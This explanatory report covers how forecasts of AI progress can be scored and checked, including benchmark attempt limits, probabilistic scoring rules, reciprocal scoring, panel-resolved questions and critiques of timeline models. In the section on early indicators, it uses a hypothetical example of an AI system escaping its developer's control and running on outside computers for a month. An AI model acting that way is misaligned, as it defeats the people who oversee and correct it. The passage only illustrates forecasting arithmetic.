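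Unless a forecast limits attempts and spending, a high score may show only that somebody paid for many tries. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. OpenAI's early score of 71.7% for o3 on SWE-bench Verified used the best of five attempts. Binksmith and colleagues refused to count it, because human engineers have no access to the hidden tests used to pick the best attempt. Epoch AI's later write-up nevertheless lists 71.7% as the score after o3.

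AI Digest's 2026 survey has a more detailed rule, which also appears in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*. AI systems may use any tools that give them no unfair advantage over the people who took the test, and the computing must not cost more than paying people to do the same work equally well. The organisers can adjust or disqualify scores if there is evidence that a model was trained on the answers.

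A fixed budget is easier to check than the cost of human labour. For example, Epoch AI (2026) tests models on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and gives each model one attempt per problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time.

### Withdrawn measures and the judge

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the risk framework on which AI Digest had based four questions. The new framework had no persuasion category, which voided a question to which the median participant had given 40%. It also tracked chemical and biological risks differently, and in May Binksmith and colleagues announced that they wouldn't be able to resolve the question about those risks either. Epoch AI's final results nevertheless count it as a "yes", which gives someone who had said 30% a squared error of 0.49 instead of no score. If the question had specified how it would be resolved if the framework changed,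 that decision would have been made before anyone knew whom it would favour.

Voiding questions can also bias the scores, because benchmarks often become useless when AI systems outgrow them. METR, for example, published its warning about horizons above 16 hours on the day it added Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had reached that range. If organisers void every question of this kind, they remove those on which progress was fastest, and people who expected fast progress get no credit for being right. When a system passes the top of the measurable range and the question's threshold lies within that range, the question should resolve as "yes".

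Naming a replacement benchmark in advance is also risky. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. The judge therefore needs to be able to reject a faulty replacement.

Some forecasts will need judgment to score, however carefully they are worded. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra gave a 20% chance that by the end of the year AI would be able to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that it could write up the work by itself. Cotra, grading herself on Planned Obsolescence (2026), called the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit". Two AI models that helped her grade gave different answers on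 whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. Her forecast on the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad was easy to score because several systems got full marks.

According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a program tests each solution proposed for Epoch's collection of open problems, and a mathematician must then confirm it before it counts on the main chart.

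### Scoring a range

For a numerical result, such as a benchmark score, the continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to a whole distribution. For every possible value x, the forecast implies a probability F(x) that the result will be x or lower. The score adds up the squared errors of all those probabilities:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − I(x))² dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the result was x or lower and 0 if it was higher. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the same units as the result. If the forecast is a single number, the score is its distance from the result. The table compares three forecasts of a benchmark score.

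| Forecast | Score if the result is 40% | Score if the result is 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 40% | 0 | 15 |
| Spread evenly from 30% to 50% | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| Spread evenly from 20% to 80% | 6.7 | 5.4 |

Under this score, a narrow forecast does well if it is right and badly if it is wrong, so forecasters do best to state the spread they believe. Nane and Cooke found the score more forgiving than Cooke's classical model, because it is insensitive to whether forecasts are consistently too high or too low. To detect such bias, anyone using the score should also count how often results fall above the forecaster's median.

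If a forecaster gives only an 80% range, a proper score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. With a result of 55%, a range of 30% to 50% scores 20 + 10 × 5 = 70, and a range of 20% to 80% scores 60. In AI Digest's survey, 87% of the 80% ranges for SWE-bench Verified contained the result, compared with 58% of those for revenue. Such hit rates are not enough to score forecasts, because a forecaster could get a perfect 80% by giving an absurdly wide range four times out of five and an impossible one the fifth time.

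### Scoring a date

A date forecast can earn a score every year, even before the event happens. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the event happens by the end of 2027 and 28% by the end of 2028, the chance for 2028, if 2027 passes without it, is 0.18/0.90, or 20%. Calling that yearly chance h, the log score is

ln(1 − h) for a year without the event, and ln(h) for the year in which it happens

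The yearly scores add up to the logarithm of the probability that the original forecast gave to the actual year. Scoring each year separately therefore doesn't change the total, and it gives readers a partial result early.

Suppose two forecasters each assume the event has a constant yearly chance until it happens, but one has a median of 2 years and the other a median of 14. A median of m years implies a yearly chance of 1 − 0.5^(1/m), which is 29.3% for the first forecaster and 4.8% for the second.

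| | Log score, 2-year median | Log score, 14-year median | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event in the first year | −0.35 | −0.05 | The longer forecast, by 1.35 to 1 |
| Event in the first year | −1.23 | −3.03 | The shorter forecast, by about 6 to 1 |

The odds in the last column are ratios of probabilities. A quiet first year has a 95.2% chance under the longer forecast and a 70.7% chance under the shorter one, so the odds are 95.2/70.7, or 1.35. Each further quiet year multiplies the odds again.

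| Quiet years in a row | Odds for the longer forecast | Probability of the longer forecast, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 to 1 | 57% |
| 3 | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| 5 | 4.4 to 1 | 82% |
| 7 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 10 | 19.5 to 1 | 95% |

A few years without the event are weak evidence against a short timeline. Even if the shorter forecast is right, there is about a 35% chance that three years will pass without the event. The event should arrive after the median date half the time, so people are wrong to treat the median as a deadline and declare the forecaster refuted when it passes. Still, someone who began undecided between the two forecasts should lean toward the longer one after five years without the event.

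One event can outweigh several years without one. If the event first happens in the fourth year, the whole record still favours the shorter forecast by about 2.5 to 1. The record would favour the longer forecast only if the event first happened in the eighth year or later.

A forecaster with a constant yearly chance will say every year that the median is two years away. These forecasts are consistent, though they sound evasive. Under yearly scoring, each year without the event adds 0.35 to this forecaster's penalty and 0.05 to the rival's.

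Timeline forecasts rarely assume the same chance of arrival every year. Someone with a median of five years might give the first year only 3% and put most of the probability later. If the capability doesn't arrive in the first year, that result very slightly favours their forecast over one with a 14-year median that gave the year 4.8%. A median alone doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks arrival is in each early year, so forecasters should publish a probability for each one. They should also avoid giving any year exactly zero, because the log score's penalty is infinite if the capability arrives that year.

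### Scoring the trend alongside

AI systems' test scores mostly rise, so the fair baseline is a forecast that continues the trend, as it is for Europe's rising summer temperatures. Organisers should fix the formula for this forecast beforehand, enter it in every forecasting contest, and judge forecasters by how much they improve on it.

The Manifold market on METR's horizons uses a suitable formula, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons against release date, for models that set a record over the previous twelve months, and calculates the doubling time from the slope. One commenter calculated a doubling time of 3.7 months as of Opus 4.6. Starting from that model's 12-hour horizon in early February, this gives about 90 hours by the end of 2026. For the whole period since 2024, the same commenter calculated 88.6 days (about 2.9 months), which gives nearly 160 hours. Because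 the choice of period changes the forecast this much, the organiser has to make it before the results are in.

The organiser must also choose in advance whether to score errors in hours or on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a forecaster predicts 40 hours, the trend gives 90, and the result is 60. The forecaster is off by 20 hours and the trend by 30, so the forecaster does better in hours. But both are wrong by a factor of 1.5, so they tie on a logarithmic scale, which makes more sense for a quantity that keeps doubling. If the forecaster gives a full range, the trend forecast needs a range too, and the organiser can base it on how far the same formula missed in earlier years.

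### Keeping the record

A score means little if forecasters can decide afterwards which forecasts to count. Someone who makes ten bold predictions, each with a 20% chance, can expect two to come true, and will look remarkably accurate if nobody hears about the other eight. A sound record lists every forecast, including those on questions that later became void, with its date and the full wording of the question. If a forecast is too sensitive to publish, the forecaster can post a cryptographic hash of the text and use it later to prove that the words haven't changed.

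Forecasters should be free to change their minds, but they should add the new number below the old one, not replace it. In early 2026, for example, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her software forecasts from the month before already felt much too conservative, but the original forecasts still stood for grading.

Dates also matter when comparing forecasters, since a later forecast can draw on more news. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), published by Bright Line Watch, which surveys political experts, contains forecasts by three AI systems. One system's forecasts date from 16 June and another's from as late as 27 July. The page gives these dates and lets readers see which questions changed after the forecasts.

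The grader should be someone other than the forecaster. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decided how questions resolved and chose the scoring method for AI Digest's 2025 survey, so he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard, as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains. Anonymity kept him from getting public credit, but three of his colleagues were listed by name, so he was still judging forecasts by people he worked with. An outside grader who sees the evidence on each question, but not the forecasts, would not have this conflict.

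## What can check AI forecasts that resolve too late to score?

Someone who says today that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 won't get a useful score for it. The obvious substitute is their record on questions that resolve sooner. One aim of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was to learn whether such a record is linked to people's views about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the tournament's median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, the median superforecaster gave it 1%, and the two groups were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI.

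After 38 short-run questions resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on them with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. More accurate forecasters didn't tend to give higher or lower estimates, so a reader can't use short-run accuracy to choose between 6% and 1%.

This doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions, because testing that would require knowing what happens by 2100. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

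Risk estimates can also depend heavily on the answer format. In a survey of the public discussed in comments on the institute's announcement, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, but nobody had measured it.

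*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a subject with slow feedback and few good proxies for long-run outcomes. The available checks can expose some faults in a forecast decades before it resolves, but a forecast that passes all of them could still be wrong.

### Scoring people against one another

If a question won't resolve in time, an organiser can score forecasts against other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing people with good track records into two separate groups and paying each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. Forecasters who expect the other group to research the question carefully should expect its median to be close to the truth, so their best guess at that median is their own best estimate of the answer.

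Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can win by agreeing on any answer, even a careless one. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all their answers match. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if one of them always does the serious modelling, and the other two know it, they can win only by answering 500 million too.

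Private knowledge creates another problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in a little-known language should ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But the article helps only if whoever finds it persuades the rest, because one person can barely move a median.

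Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, less than a month ahead. One group competed to be the most accurate, and another to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, with prizes in both. A control group knew that its prizes would go to people drawn at random. The table shows the median error relative to the control group's average, in standard deviations, so lower is better.

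| | Error of best guess | Error across the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |

Scoring people on how closely they matched superforecasters worked as well as ordinary scoring on the first measure and slightly worse on the second (p = 0.03). Both scored groups did better than the control group, which is good evidence that people forecast better when they expect a score. The scored groups also spent a few minutes longer on the survey.

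These questions favored the method, though. When everyone can look up last week's oil price, forecasters can naturally converge on an answer based on the facts. On extinction by 2100, they may find it easiest to converge on a well-known published estimate.

Groups that agree can also share an error. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters to predict US Covid deaths under 13 policies. The teams didn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, while the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

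Reciprocal scoring can't detect an error that both groups share, and it penalises forecasters who avoid that error. Suppose both groups give an event a 10% chance when the evidence supports 60%. A forecaster who says 60% is 50 points from the other group's median and gets a squared error of 0.25, while one who says 10% gets zero. This matters for AI because good forecasters have been wrong together. Superforecasters gave the gold-medal result at the mathematics olympiad a 2.3% chance, so a contestant who said 50% in 2022 would have scored badly against them for three years.

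Skill at predicting other people's views may not be good evidence of accuracy about the world either. In the 2022 tournament, those who best predicted other participants' views gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. This may be because people find it easier to predict a group whose views they share. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on whether computers could have conscious experiences, found no significant link between this skill and people's own forecasts after correcting for the number of comparisons.

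### Peer prediction

A related family of methods, called peer prediction, compares forecasters with one another more often, to keep them working while they wait for outcomes. Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, used a version that pays

agreement with a peer on the same question − agreement with that peer across two different questions

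The second term removes the reward for giving the same answer to every question. Two people who always say 90% agree as much across different questions as they do on the same question, so they score zero. To score higher, they have to give high answers on the same questions and low answers on the same others. They could do this by studying the news or by sharing a mistaken theory.

Mandal and colleagues recruited 891 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to forecast 18 events over one week in 2018. Three groups were paid for accuracy, paid daily based on their peers' forecasts, or paid both ways. A fourth group was paid for accuracy and received a daily message showing how their peer-based scores ranked. Workers who were paid daily returned more often and revised their forecasts more. But average accuracy on the final day was between 0.717 and 0.726 in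 all four groups (1 is perfect), and the differences weren't significant.

More activity didn't clearly produce better forecasts. When Mandal and colleagues combined forecasts, the groups with daily payments sometimes did worse on easy questions, perhaps because the payments encouraged needless changes. They expect the version with daily rankings to do best over longer periods, but their experiment lasted only one week, which is too short to test this.

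### Questions that a panel will settle

An organiser can also let people's opinions decide the outcome. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of LEAP, its standing panel, for the chance that more than half of LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, for no more than five times the cost.

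The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Together, the two medians imply about a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% only some years later.

A vote settles the question without requiring everyone to accept one test of intelligence, but forecasters are then partly predicting the voters' opinions. The institute planned to run LEAP's surveys until 2028, so somebody may have to assemble a new panel, whose members may be easier or harder to convince than the current ones.

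This went wrong with an earlier LEAP question. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute's report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the question, and titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* explained why the predicted share of members differs from the probability of rapid progress.

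Suppose a panellist believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. The institute scores the question by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

A panellist with the same view of her colleagues would answer 23% if she believed that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. If the scoring used absolute error instead of squared error, a panellist who believed that rapid progress had a 23% chance should answer 20%, because that is the share in the more likely case.

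Probably few panellists did this arithmetic. The question ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread it. As titotal notes, nobody can now tell which question each person was answering. According to the forum post that first raised the problem, even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, which leaves no suitable choice for someone who expects less.

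The institute corrected its wording but defended asking about the panel. A question about what the panel will say can be scored in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress was "rapid". The institute also said the error didn't affect the report's main findings, and titotal agrees that one question out of 18 doesn't discredit the rest. He suggests asking panellists first for their own probability, then for the panel's most common choice, and then for the share who would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. The first answer shows what the panellist believes, and the other two can be scored.

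### Early events that should separate rival views

People who disagree about 2100 may also disagree about something that will be known by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in two groups, one that gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 and one that gave it a 0.12% chance. They worked together to find the questions resolving by 2030 that they expected to change their minds the most.

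For example, suppose the event is that an AI system escapes its developer's control and survives on outside computers for a month. These are invented forecasts from each side:

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event by 2030 | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of catastrophe if the event happens | 30% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 13.3% | 0.07% |

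The other rows determine the last one, because today's probability has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by the chance of each outcome. Anyone who would become more worried if the event happened must therefore become less worried if it didn't. Writing down the numbers in advance prevents a forecaster from treating both results as confirmation.

The first row can be scored. If the event happens, the evidence favours the worried forecaster by 8 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptic by about 1.6 to 1 (95% against 60%). But neither result tests the step from the event to a catastrophe, and even after the event the two forecasters would still put the probability of catastrophe at 30% and 1%. A forecaster who is right about the next four years because they understand AI companies can still be wrong about the century because they misjudge how governments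 will respond.

Events that opposing forecasters predict differently may also be hard to find. In the 2022 tournament, the participants most concerned about AI risk and those least concerned agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-term indicators. If both sides give an event a 60% chance, its outcome can't show which side to trust.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away to learn which kinds of forecaster predict AI best. It acknowledges that applying these short-term track records to distant questions is still an unsolved problem.

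Conditional forecasts don't necessarily show causation, which is a well-known flaw. Astral Codex Ten explains that a bad economy may help a party win an election and then continue, so a forecast of the economy if that party wins doesn't show what effect the party would have. This flaw matters less for early indicators of a catastrophe, because an indicator only needs to be more likely in worlds heading for the catastrophe, even if it doesn't cause it.

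AI systems could in principle produce thousands of conditional forecasts. But the institute's staff told Astral Codex Ten that asking a system to adopt a fast-timelines view doesn't work, because the system just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what that view implies.

### Do the revisions make sense?

Evaluators can check how a forecaster's probabilities change before the outcome is known. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance but expects to say 40% next year, whatever the news, should say 40% now. A forecaster who uses evidence consistently gives the same probability today that they expect, on average, to give next year.

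Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, test whether a forecaster's changes in probability are consistent. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecast probability, so it is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. On average, a consistent forecaster's movement equals the reduction in uncertainty.

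The proof is short. Let p be today's probability and p′ the next one, with the average of p′ equal to p. The average squared change is then the average of p′² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − average of p′(1 − p′) = average of p′² − p²

which is the same quantity.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, rises to 80%, falls to 40% and ends at 100% when the event happens.

| Revision | Movement | Uncertainty removed |
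|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 80% to 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 40% to 100% | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Total | 0.61 | 0.25 |

The forecaster's movement of 0.61 is more than twice the fall in uncertainty, but it is well short of what would show overreaction to news. The two are equal only on average, and a consistent forecaster will sometimes meet misleading evidence and later have to reverse the change. A consistent forecaster's movement can't be negative and must average 0.25 from this starting point, so from these facts alone, it could reach 0.61 at most 41% of the time (0.25/0.61). By the same reasoning, movement must exceed 5 to reject consistency with 95% confidence. Augenblick and Rabin prove that 2.07 is enough, and their simulations suggest that the true threshold is about 1.31.

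The test is more useful with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to Good Judgment Project data from more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. Movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20% on average, and people who moved their forecasts too much on one question tended to do so on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were about equal after they removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

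Long-range AI forecasts are rarely revised often enough for this test. For a common version of it, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take 300 ten-point revisions because each contributes only 0.01. The test also can't detect a forecaster who ignores all news. Someone who says 50% every year until 2100 has no movement and removes no uncertainty, so they pass until the question resolves.

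The test applies to probabilities, but most published AI timelines are medians. The median date for general AI on Metaculus fell by more than a decade between early 2022 and late 2023. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model gave a date for the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model's. Neither change shows that anyone reasoned badly. The Metaculus median can also move because the group of forecasters changes.

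A median can also drift later without any inconsistency, as it does for a forecaster who gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year. If that chance is 10%, the probability that AGI arrives within the next four years is 34%. If the first year passes without AGI, the probability for the remaining three falls to 27%, and if AGI arrives, it rises to 100%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by their 90% and 10% chances, equals the original 34%. To check revisions, a reader therefore needs each forecast to include the probability that AGI arrives by the same fixed date, such as the end of 2030.

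The test doesn't work on averages on a scale either, so the rise in LEAP's ratings of AI's effect on society between summer 2025 and spring 2026 can't be tested directly. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any path of expected values could come from a consistent person, unless we also know how uncertain that person was. LEAP does collect a probability for each level of the scale, so the institute could run a version of the test on those. But the result would mean little, because each person made only one revision and everyone was reacting to the same nine months of news.

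### Bets between named people

To bet, two people have to agree on wording and put money on their disagreement, but they don't need an exchange or an organiser. A bet reveals less about their beliefs than stated probabilities would. If two people bet at even odds on whether AGI will arrive by 2035, and both care only about the expected payment, one puts the chance above 50% and the other below, but their estimates could be 51% and 49% or 95% and 5%.

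Someone who bets on an outcome that would make money worthless can't collect if they win, so the other bettor usually pays them first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to end the world. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not done so by the start of 2030.

Inferring a probability from the terms requires accounting for interest. If Yudkowsky could earn 2% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $129 in 13 years. He would expect to profit if he thought the chance of the world ending was above roughly 35%, because at 35% his expected repayment is 0.65 × $200, or $130. But the arrangement is also a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, so somebody who would otherwise borrow at a higher rate could accept it without believing that AI is dangerous.

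Raising the stakes would make the bet more informative, but Caplan would have to worry about whether Yudkowsky could repay him. Bets on AI making everyone rich have a milder version of the problem, because the winner gets the money when it has become less valuable. Betting on an early indicator avoids both problems, but it tests only the early part of the argument.

### Checking the argument

Reviewers can look for mistakes in a forecast's reasoning without waiting for it to resolve. Reviewers of scientific papers often disagree, but anyone can check a reported error in a published model. For example, in June 2025 titotal published a long critique of AI 2027's timelines model, which estimated when AI would surpass the best human programmers.

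One of his main objections was to the assumption, included in the model as one of several possibilities, that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, then 4.05, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 5/(1 − 0.9), or 50 months, so the time horizon would become infinite by then, whatever its starting length.

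The table shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) with and without this assumption.

| Horizon today | Each doubling 10% faster | Every doubling takes 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 31 months | 47 months |
| 15 seconds | 40 months | 76 months |

Making today's AI 60 times less capable delays the predicted arrival by only nine months under the first assumption, compared with about 30 months under the second. So the forecast depends much more on a guess about the shape of the curve than on measurements of current systems. A reader could find this out in 2025, without waiting to see whether such programmers arrived.

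The forecast's lead authors accepted some of the criticisms, promised corrections and paid titotal $500 in thanks. They didn't accept that the errors undermined their conclusion that superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility. The new model of December 2025 gave later dates mainly because it projected that AI would speed up research less before fully automating coding. That change can't be attributed entirely to the critique, since the authors had also seen several more months of evidence.

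Finding a mistake in a forecast doesn't show what the right forecast is. An author can correct one assumption and reach the same date by adjusting another, and AI may progress quickly even if the argument for expecting it is bad. A forecasting model with no errors can still omit whatever turns out to matter most.

Argument can also fail to change minds. In the 2022 tournament, few people changed their forecasts much, despite the rewards for persuasion. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the details, and another wished for live calls to explore the disagreements. titotal had an easier task, because the model he critiqued was public and he could show exactly where it went wrong.
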